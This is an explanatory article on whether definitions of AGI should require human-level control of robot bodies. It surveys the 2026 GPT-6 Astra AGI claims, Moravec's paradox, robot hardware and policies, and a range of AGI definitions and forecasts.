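# Human-level control of robot bodies and the definition of AGI

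## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches humans across a broad range of abilities. Researchers and companies disagree about which abilities to include, particularly physical ones such as carrying a tray upstairs, folding a shirt or finding a key at the bottom of a bag. An AI system can do these things only through a machine, usually a robot. AI that senses and acts through a body is called embodied AI. Whether a system that cannot control a body should count as AGI became a practical dispute in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived in a model made for work on a computer.

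### The claim of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That day he would not declare Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf, but he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman told reporters that it no longer was. He now called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a phrase Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes from The New Stack's report of the briefing.

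The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) was blunter. It reports that Brockman told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI, though it also quotes him leaving the decision to the reader. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". His statements amount to a personal belief and a guess about how people will later date the arrival of AGI.

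OpenAI's written material was even more reserved. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions AGI only in the name of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. It presents the model as the leading one for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and it reports no test with a robot. A shorter announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with the promise "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" and mentions AGI only in restating the company's aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

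Brockman's own standard seems to have been a computer-based one. He told reporters that computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary software through the screen as a person would do it, could mark the start of the AGI era, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). Earlier in 2026, in remarks that appear in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AI to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. By that standard a missing body counts for nothing. By a standard that includes physical work, the launch supplied no evidence either way. (OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, although the Hindustan Times reports that the model can learn to paint when someone connects it to a robotic arm.)

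Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported both the declaration and the stock market's indifference to it. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in the answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such announcements, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise complained that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

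Other critics spoke to the Australian publication Information Age. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His doubt was about cognitive abilities, and he did not mention bodies. OpenAI has one definition of AGI based on economically valuable work and another that describes systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans the second definition meant, and smarter at what. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". The ARC Prize Foundation, which had just recorded a near-perfect score for Astra on the latest of its ARC-AGI tests, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

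### Three questions that people run together

Whether AI now controls robot bodies as well as people control their own is a question of fact. Experimenters can answer it for each task by timing robots and counting their failures, and the answer will change as robots improve.

Whether AGI should by definition require human-level control of a robot body is a question about the meaning of a word. No experiment can settle it, because two people may agree on everything that robots can and cannot do and still disagree about what counts as "general". A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, which Siegler quotes, uses a strict definition, under which a system that probably cannot dribble a basketball "with smarts" does not have general intelligence. Arguments for and against such a rule have to be based on the purpose of the word.

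Intelligence may require a body. Some researchers suspect that a system that has never touched or moved anything cannot properly understand the world its words describe. If they are right, lacking a body would impair a system's thinking as well as its ability to do housework.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may believe that a mind can develop without a body and still want AGI to cover plumbing, because plumbing is work that people do. Someone else may think that a system must learn through a body but still call it AGI after its makers have moved it to a data centre. Public discussion seldom separates the questions. PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* starts from Elon Musk's statement that Tesla's Optimus robots could one day reach AGI, and takes it to suggest that work on robots could lead to AGI by a shorter route than work on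 programs that run only in data centres. That thesis is about how to build a general intelligence. It could be true even if every existing robot is clumsy, and it does not imply that a clumsy system cannot be AGI.

### The parts of a robot

A robot has sensors, which measure its surroundings and its own state, and motors, which move it. Cameras are the most common sensors for the surroundings. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec also listed scanning lasers, sonar, infrared detectors and contact sensors, all of which laboratories had already tried. Sensors inside the robot measure the angle of each joint or the tilt of the torso. Most robots use electric motors, which are efficient and easy to control precisely. Moravec complained in 1991 that standard motors were heavy and needed equally heavy gears. The head of the robot company Reflex told the *Hindustan Times*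 that the consumer drone market has since produced smaller, stronger motors that also suit robot arms and fingers.

Engineers describe how a body can move by counting its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. A door on a hinge has one, since it can only swing. A human arm has seven, with three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three in the forearm and wrist. The count matters because whatever controls the body must choose a value for every degree of freedom at every moment, and each added degree multiplies the number of possible combinations. If each could take only ten positions, the arm would have ten million postures. Adding the robot hand that Moravec thought the most elegant of its day, which had three fingers with three controlled joints each, would multiply that number by a billion.

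Many robots have a gripper, a simple pincer that opens and closes, instead of a hand. A dexterous hand costs more than a pincer, and many jobs don't need one. The main product of Reflex, a company with premises in Brooklyn, is a two-metre robot with multi-jointed arms that end in pincers and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. It still counts as a humanoid robot, meaning one with roughly human shape and proportions.

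Sensors and motors do nothing useful until something connects them. The policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. In the usual notation

a_t = π(o_t, g)

where o_t stands for the sensor readings at time t, g for the goal or instruction, π for the policy and a_t for the action, for example a target angle for each joint. The robot moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The repetition allows correction: if a cup slips, the next readings differ from what they would have been, and a good policy tightens the grip.

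Programmers once wrote such programs entirely by hand. Moravec described the result as a list of steps, "Do step A, then B, then C". He imagined a kitchen robot that bangs its elbow on the same cabinet every time it chops beef, because the list gives it no alternative. He expected the next generation to have alternatives at each step, each with a numerical weight. A collision would lower the weight of the choice that led to it, and after enough collisions the robot would chop with its other hand. Today's learned policies are also produced by adjusting numbers based on results, on a far larger scale. Many developers train them in simulation, where a computer can run repetitions in seconds that would take a physical robot much longer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

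### Limits of the body and limits of the controller

A robot may drop a plate because its fingers are too weak or insensitive to hold one under any program, or because its policy moved adequate fingers wrongly. Only the second failure counts against the AI. Conversely, a robot with a mediocre policy may win a race because its motors are powerful. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, helps to tell these cases apart, because if the person succeeds with the same robot, its body was good enough.

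The Hindustan Times reports that the fastest, strongest and most agile robots far exceed human capabilities, and that the top robot hands match or surpass human dexterity. Robot bodies have also become much cheaper. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, paid around $1m for one of his first humanoids in the mid-2000s and estimates that an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025.

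The hardware still has weaknesses that no policy can remove. A larger battery makes a robot heavier, and the extra weight drains the battery. Wires break after enough bending, so Reflex wants those in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A robot strong enough for hard labour is a danger to the people beside it. Righetti also notes that robot hands, though dexterous, lack the sensitivity of human hands. People can find a single grain of sand by touch and notice small differences in temperature between the things they pick up. Touch depends on both hardware and policy, since someone must build the sensors and then write or train a policy that uses them.

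The controller has a different typical weakness, which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Like a blindfolded gymnast, a robot can impressively perform a routine it has rehearsed in simulation, but it falls over when it meets a kerb or a small child. Stronger legs would not help, because the robot's policy cannot adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought in early 2025 that the controller was the decisive problem. "It's not because we can't build a robot," he said in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He said the difficulty was making robots smart enough, and that no machine came close to a cat's understanding of the physical world. Robots have improved since, and he probably underrated the problem of touch, but a test of AI should examine the weakness he identified, the robot's intelligence.

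### Moravec's paradox

OpenAI reports that its model Astra helped to prove new theorems about prime numbers, while engineers still struggle to get a robot over a kerb. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, a pattern roboticists have known for decades, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

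His 1991 essay gives the history behind the remark. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, expecting the reasoning programs to start dealing with the real world. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec rated this well below the performance of a six-month-old child. Two decades later little had changed. Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving ordinary chess pieces on a board.

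Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, though they didn't notice this until they could compare themselves with computers. They also didn't admire their own skill at walking and grasping, because every healthy person has it and uses it mostly without awareness. An engineer who tries to copy an ability that feels effortless is therefore likely to be copying what older and more refined parts of the brain do.

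Moravec rated the average computer of 1991 as roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement. He estimated that matching a whole human brain would take ten trillion operations per second. A single modern AI chip exceeds that figure, so if he was anywhere near right, a lack of computing power no longer explains the difficulty. Robot makers now tend to blame a shortage of data. "We have a big lack of data," William Shi of the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot told the Hindustan Times. Language models could learn from text that already existed, but nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands and legs do. Moravec was too hopeful when he predicted that the first universal robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010 and that some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals.

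The paradox describes AI's first decades well, but its value as a prediction is doubtful. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, not which problems will turn out to be hard. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little attention, and people remember the striking mismatches. If Narayanan is right, we can't infer from Astra's mathematics, or from how long ago a skill evolved, whether robotics is advanced or behind.

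## Which definitions of AGI require physical ability

A definition of AGI has a physical requirement if a system must be able to do physical tasks to satisfy it. Few definitions state this openly, so readers usually have to infer it. One way is to consider an AI that can do everything a person can do at a computer but cannot move objects. If this system would fail the definition however well it reasoned, the definition has a physical requirement. Sometimes the answer depends on a word that the definition's author never explained, which leaves the definition unclear.

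Defining AGI as AI that matches humans at most tasks leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes. Physical requirements also vary greatly in difficulty. It is far easier for a robot to pass a test once, with tools its makers chose, than for a single system to match skilled workers in every trade. Comparisons of definitions should therefore cover how well a system must perform, whom it must match and whether one system has to do everything.

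### Definitions without a physical requirement

Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence in 1950, long before anyone spoke of AGI. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so an AI without a body could pass. Turing thought it an advantage that the test drew a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

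Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI decades later, in a 1997 article on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 and supplied it for a book that Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. The definition in that book, published in 2007, does not require a body. It describes AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve kinds it did not know about when it was created.

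In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) explicitly exclude physical tasks from AGI. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests and drew six principles from them, the third of which limits AGI to cognitive and metacognitive tasks. By "cognitive" they mean non-physical, and their examples of metacognitive ability are learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for help. They accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require it for AGI.

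Their scale also compares systems with skilled adults. "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Counting only people who have the skill relevant to each task raises the bar. A system's English essays, for example, are compared only with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert AGI", one level higher, must reach the 90th percentile.

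*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The AGI score has ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, and speed. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Under the criteria for judging AGI claims in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition earns a high mark for naming its comparison group precisely.

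Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or actuators (the parts that produce movement). The closest thing to a motor skill on their list is "pointer fluency", which is how quickly and accurately a system moves something like a virtual mouse.

The theory they borrowed is wider than their score. A table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, lists 16 broad abilities. Five bodily ones have no domain in the AGI score:

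- olfactory abilities (smell)
- tactile abilities (touch)
- kinesthetic abilities (sensing the position and movement of one's own body)
- psychomotor abilities (skilled movement)
- psychomotor speed

The theory therefore did not require the exclusion. It did offer some precedent, since the 2026 paper does not include these five or domain-specific knowledge among the ten abilities it treats as primary. McGrew also co-authored the AGI definition.

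### Definitions with a physical requirement

The best-known physical test for AGI comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in a *PC World* interview in July 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Later writers often date the idea to 2010. According to *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel and his co-authors turned the prediction into a possible definition of AGI in 2012. Their robot has to "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in a cabinet.

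A disembodied AI would fail the coffee test even if it could explain every step. The test requires a robot to work in unfamiliar surroundings, but it has no time limit, required success rate or human comparison group, and making coffee takes little strength or agility. A judge could therefore either pass or fail a slow robot that succeeded in one house.

Goertzel also suggested a "robot college student" that enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree. "Robot" suggests a body, although a machine could probably earn a degree by distance learning without one. MIRI listed the coffee test before the degree because it seemed easier, but Moravec's paradox gives reason to doubt that it is.

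In 2022 Gary Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. The definition does not mention a body, but one of the five tasks he offered as a gauge requires physical ability, which is to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The cooking task is harder than making coffee, because a cook handles many ingredients and tools, and Marcus's standard is competence at a job. In 2025 he co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not include the cooking task.

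Robotics researchers have started to use separate names for AGI with a body. In the survey *Physical AI* (October 19, 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team calls its long-term goal "Physical AGI", meaning a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable physical action, and that solves unfamiliar problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. The team describes such a system along four dimensions. Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which it works, and depth is how well it performs within that range. Plasticity is how efficiently it can learn something it lacks, and continuity is whether it retains what it has learned.

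These dimensions close some loopholes in the coffee test. The number of named tasks is a poor measure of breadth, the team argues, because many tasks use the same grasp, while a small change in friction can require quite different control. The survey also counts human demonstrations and manual adjustments as part of the effort needed to learn a new task. A robot that makes coffee only after an engineer has spent a week helping it in the kitchen would therefore get less credit than one that needs no help. However, the survey sets no passing score, and its term "capable humans" is vaguer than "well-educated adult".

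Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, use the term "Embodied AGI" for embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world with human-level proficiency. They divide the way there into five levels, which they modelled on the levels of autonomous driving:

- **L1:** The robot reliably does one well-defined job, such as grasping objects, including in places it has not seen before.
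- **L2:** It breaks an instruction into steps, such as grasping and then cutting, but stays within a fixed library of skills.
- **L3:** It handles very different kinds of task and adapts in real time, but is unreliable when a task is entirely new.
- **L4:** It copes with a broad range of unseen tasks and can predict the physical results of its actions.
- **L5:** It is an all-purpose robot that meets people's daily needs and has human-like cognition, including self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships.

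In 2025 Wang and Sun placed the field between levels L1 and L2. Their top level is a poor measure of physical control alone, since a robot that moved as well as any person but had no sense of its own identity would not reach it. They also describe Embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, which allows for AGI without a body.

### The Metaculus questions and the 38-month gap

Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, hosts two questions about when AGI will arrive. The question about a "weakly general" system has no physical requirement and the one about a "general" system does, so comparing their forecasts seems to offer a measure of how long robotics will delay AGI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria for the first question. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question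 on the forecasting site Manifold, gives the criteria for the second. Each question requires a single unified system that passes four tests.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | At least 90% on a robust Winograd test, which checks what the words in ambiguous sentences refer to | At least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large question-and-answer set |
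| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Game or robotics | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembly of a model Ferrari |
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some humans |

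The question's robotics test requires a system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, satisfactorily and without help, using suitable actuators and human-readable instructions. The system must handle small parts precisely and complete a long sequence of steps in the right order. It doesn't need legs, balance or speed, and it can work at a bench that the developers have prepared. One successful demonstration is enough. The question therefore requires physical ability, but much less than human-level control of a body.

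On October 26, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI, a gap of 38 months. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The 38 months between the two dates don't measure how long robotics will delay AGI, because the questions differ in too many other ways. The general system faces a longer and more hostile Turing test, and it has to do things that only some people can do. Both conditions could make its date later even if the model car were easy. Other rules could delay the weakly general system instead. It may have no more than nine SAT exams in its training data, and it must explore the video game after less than 100 hours of play. A developer who trained a model on a large part of the internet could easily break the SAT rule, so a very capable model might fail to qualify as weakly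 general on a technicality. The questions are also settled differently. A committee of three can declare by majority vote that general AI has arrived, while a similar panel for weakly general AI only rules on disputed cases.

The forecasts are also very uncertain. The range for the weaker question ran from September 2026 to November 2029, and the range for the general question ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so they overlap by more than a year and a half. The gap between the two medians is not a forecast of the time between the two events, because someone who expects fast progress may expect both at almost the same time. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask the same people the general question both with and without the Ferrari requirement.

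In another forecast on the same page, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Added to the September 2027 date for weak AGI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build the Ferrari. Medians from different groups cannot strictly be added this way, but the forecasters do not seem to think AI must master skilled manual work before it can become superintelligent.

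### Definitions that leave the question open

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". His 2005 version, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), requires AI programs to be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Those jobs include plumbing, nursing and roofing, so on a literal reading an AI without a body fails. But Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, which would give such an AI a partial score. He also wrote of "economically important jobs" without listing them. He later required only that people could automate the jobs, not that they had done so, partly because many present jobs will disappear.

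MIRI suggested completing Nilsson's definition with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each. Its example was the US commercial driver's licence, which has a written and a driving part. Such a list would give the definition a clear physical requirement. It would also set a very high standard, and MIRI concedes that probably no single human could pass all the exams.

OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, but "most" does not mean "all". Let p be the share of economically valuable work that needs a body. The disembodied AI can outperform humans in at most the remaining share, 1 − p, so it can satisfy the charter only if

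1 − p > 1/2, or p < 1/2.

Whether the definition has a physical requirement therefore depends on the economy and on how p is measured. In an imaginary economy with six manual workers earning $30,000 each and four office workers earning $60,000 each, p is 60% by number of workers, so AGI needs a body, but 43% by wages ($180,000 out of $420,000), so it does not. The charter's definition does not specify which measure to use.

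Morris and colleagues think OpenAI did not have robots in mind, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the charter three years earlier, when the division still existed, and a company may drop a line of research without changing its definition of the goal. The company's other description of AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans", does not mention work and has no evident physical requirement.

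Gubrud's original definition is similarly unclear about whether AGI needs physical ability. It covers systems that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need human intelligence. An AI could plan a factory's production without a body, but it would need one to replace a fitter or an infantry soldier. Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, AI that can learn "as broad a range of tasks as a human", also leaves it unclear whether the range includes physical tasks such as juggling.

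In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. One faculty is "generation", the production of outputs. It includes motor control, which they define as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". They expect a generally intelligent system to have the abilities on their list. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote the framework, although they had also co-written the 2023 paper that excluded physical tasks.

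Whether the disembodied AI would fail under this framework depends on how the scores are combined, which the group has not settled. Generation has four parts (text, audio, actions and thoughts), and actions have three (motor control, computer control and tool use). If the parts at each level counted equally, a zero for motor control would lower a system's generation score by only 1/4 × 1/3, or one twelfth, and excellent writing and speech could hide that loss. If every listed ability had to reach a minimum, motor control would be required. Burnell and colleagues say that touch, smell and the sense of temperature could be useful for jobs like cooking, but they do not include them in detail because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

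The framework defines its human comparison group more clearly, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. This group is broader than the skilled adults specified in 2023 or the well-educated adult specified by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### How definitions lost the physical world

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, believes that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In her account, given in the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Brockman's computer-based standard of 2026 closely fits that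 last definition.

Some older texts support her. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". At least two of those five tasks need a body. Gubrud was still thinking of factories and armies in 1997. In 2023 Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks in the same paragraph where they remarked that physical abilities seemed to lag behind non-physical ones. Burnell and colleagues leave out the words "industrial or military" when they quote Gubrud, which makes the term's history look less physical.

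The full sequence of dates shows a less clear pattern. Turing separated mind from body in 1950, before there were any robots whose failures could have influenced him. Moravec described the trouble with robots in 1988, but the coffee test, Marcus's cook and the model Ferrari, which all require physical ability, came later. The Metaculus question without robotics dates from January 2020, while the one with robotics refers to a model car of "circa 2021", so its present wording is probably newer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still treated it as obvious that dangerous AIs might not qualify as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars". In 2026, Google DeepMind put motor control back on its list.

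Definitions of AGI that require a body and definitions that do not have coexisted for decades, but the leading AI companies changed which ones they preferred. This is compatible with most of what Mitchell said, since she spoke of "common" definitions. Her explanation is harder to confirm. Morris and colleagues mention the lag in robotics but do not say that it was their reason for excluding physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call that exclusion "unexplained" and add that physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a different reason, which was that they wanted to measure minds. The success of language models probably mattered at least as much as the failures of robots. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that these models already were AGI because they could discuss and attempt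 such a wide range of things, and nobody would have concluded that from a robot of the time.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. He regards generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who calls a system "not yet AGI" may therefore mean that it lacks physical ability, that it doesn't outperform human experts, or both.

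### The definitions compared

The third column gives the required standard, including the people who set it where the definition names any.

| Definition | Physical requirement | Required standard | Who or what must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test (1950) | No | An interrogator cannot reliably tell the machine from a person | One machine, through typed messages |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues (2023) | No | Median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | One AI system |
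| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | No | Level of a well-educated adult in all ten domains | One AI system |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | No | Four tests that a typical college-educated person finds easy | One unified software system |
| Coffee test (2007, 2012) | Yes | Coffee made in an unfamiliar house; no comparison group | A robot |
| Marcus's cook (2022) | Yes | Competence of a working cook in any kitchen | An AI system with a robot body |
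| Metaculus, "general AI" | Yes | One satisfactory model car, plus three other tests that at least some humans can pass | One unified software system with suitable actuators |
| Embodied AGI, Wang and Sun (2025) | Yes | Human-level proficiency at open-ended real-world tasks | An embodied AI system |
| Physical AGI (2026) | Yes | Level of capable humans on unfamiliar problems in many domains | An AI system that acts in the physical world |
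| Gubrud (1997) | Unclear | Usable wherever industry or the military would need human intelligence | AI systems |
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Unclear | Acceptable performance of jobs that people ordinarily do | AI programs, not necessarily a single one |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Unclear | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous systems" |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Unclear | No fixed pass mark; comparison with adults who have an upper secondary education | One AI system, including its built-in tools |

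## Should "general" intelligence include physical work?

Definitions of AGI differ on whether to include physical work, and counting them cannot show which are right, so either choice needs a reason. The usual reason for including it is that a system that can do office work but no manual work lacks a large part of what people can do, so it isn't "general". The usual reason for leaving it out is that moving a body well and being intelligent are different things.

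### The argument from range

The case for a physical requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI is AGI only if it matches humans across the range of things that humans can do.
2. Much of that range is physical work, such as cooking, repairing machines and nursing.
3. An AI that cannot do such work, even through a suitable body, does not match humans in much of the range.
4. Such an AI is therefore not AGI.

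The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and few people would dispute that much human work is physical. If AI took over every programming job, someone would still have to grow food and deliver goods. Computer work is far more varied than chess, so supporters of the argument exaggerate when they compare an AI that works only on computers with a chess program, which beats everyone at one game and can do nothing else. The main dispute is over the premise that AGI must match the full range of human abilities. Someone who defines AGI as AI that matches human thinking rejects that premise, and the argument gives them no reason to change their definition.

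In a 2022 post on his blog, geohot, George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, defined AGI as a machine able to take almost any human job. He inferred that it must have eyes and ears, fit into spaces built for people, and run for about 16 hours on eight hours of charging. He admitted that some people cannot see or hear, but said they can't do every job. By that standard no individual has general intelligence, because nobody can do almost every job. But Hotz's most important condition was that the machine be able to learn, and people could qualify on that basis, since someone who has never nursed can train as a nurse.

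Tan and Jaiswal (2023) give a more careful version of this argument in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They argue that general-purpose robots are probably the application that most drives interest in AGI, so an AGI that could not act in the real world would be "a lot less useful or meaningful". They call this the clearest argument for embodiment but perhaps the least interesting. It is not decisive, because an AI can be less useful than people hoped and still count as AGI.

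They also answer the objection that steering an arm or avoiding obstacles belongs to robotics, while AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that the same logic could remove vision and language from AGI until only abstract planning remained. AI researchers worked on abstract planning for decades and found that it left out many of the hard parts. This reply works against anyone who already counts perception as part of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, scored vision and hearing but left out movement to avoid measuring actuators, even though the controller, not the actuators, chooses which movement to make.

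Tan and Jaiswal also make a weaker argument, that even planning a route requires understanding physical limits such as headroom and the weight a floor can bear. This is true, but an architect can work out whether a floor will hold a piano without being able to carry one. An AI could likewise know a great deal about bodies without being able to control any.

Tan and Jaiswal think a robot would also provide the most convincing evidence of AGI, since researchers have no agreed test for it. The real world is unpredictable, runs in real time and never repeats a situation exactly, yet young children cope with it. They predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced until an AI had controlled a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. By 2026 some researchers had accepted, without any such demonstration, that AGI had arrived, although many others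 had not. The prediction was based partly on the poor common sense of the language models of 2023, which are a bad guide to those of 2026. It also concerns what would convince researchers that a system is AGI, which is a separate question from what the term means.

### Problems on paper and a child's chores

In July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had met a common-sense notion of AGI for problems that people can solve on paper. Yann LeCun replied that no robot does what a ten-year-old can do the first time they are asked.

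The two statements are compatible. Wilson limited his claim to paper, and LeCun's example lies outside that limit. They disagree only about whether the limit is acceptable in a definition of AGI. LeCun's answer also combines two demands, since the child's task is physical and the child does it without rehearsal. A robot that had cleared the same table a thousand times in training would meet only the demand for physical ability. (The child has had some preparation too, in the form of ten years of handling things.)

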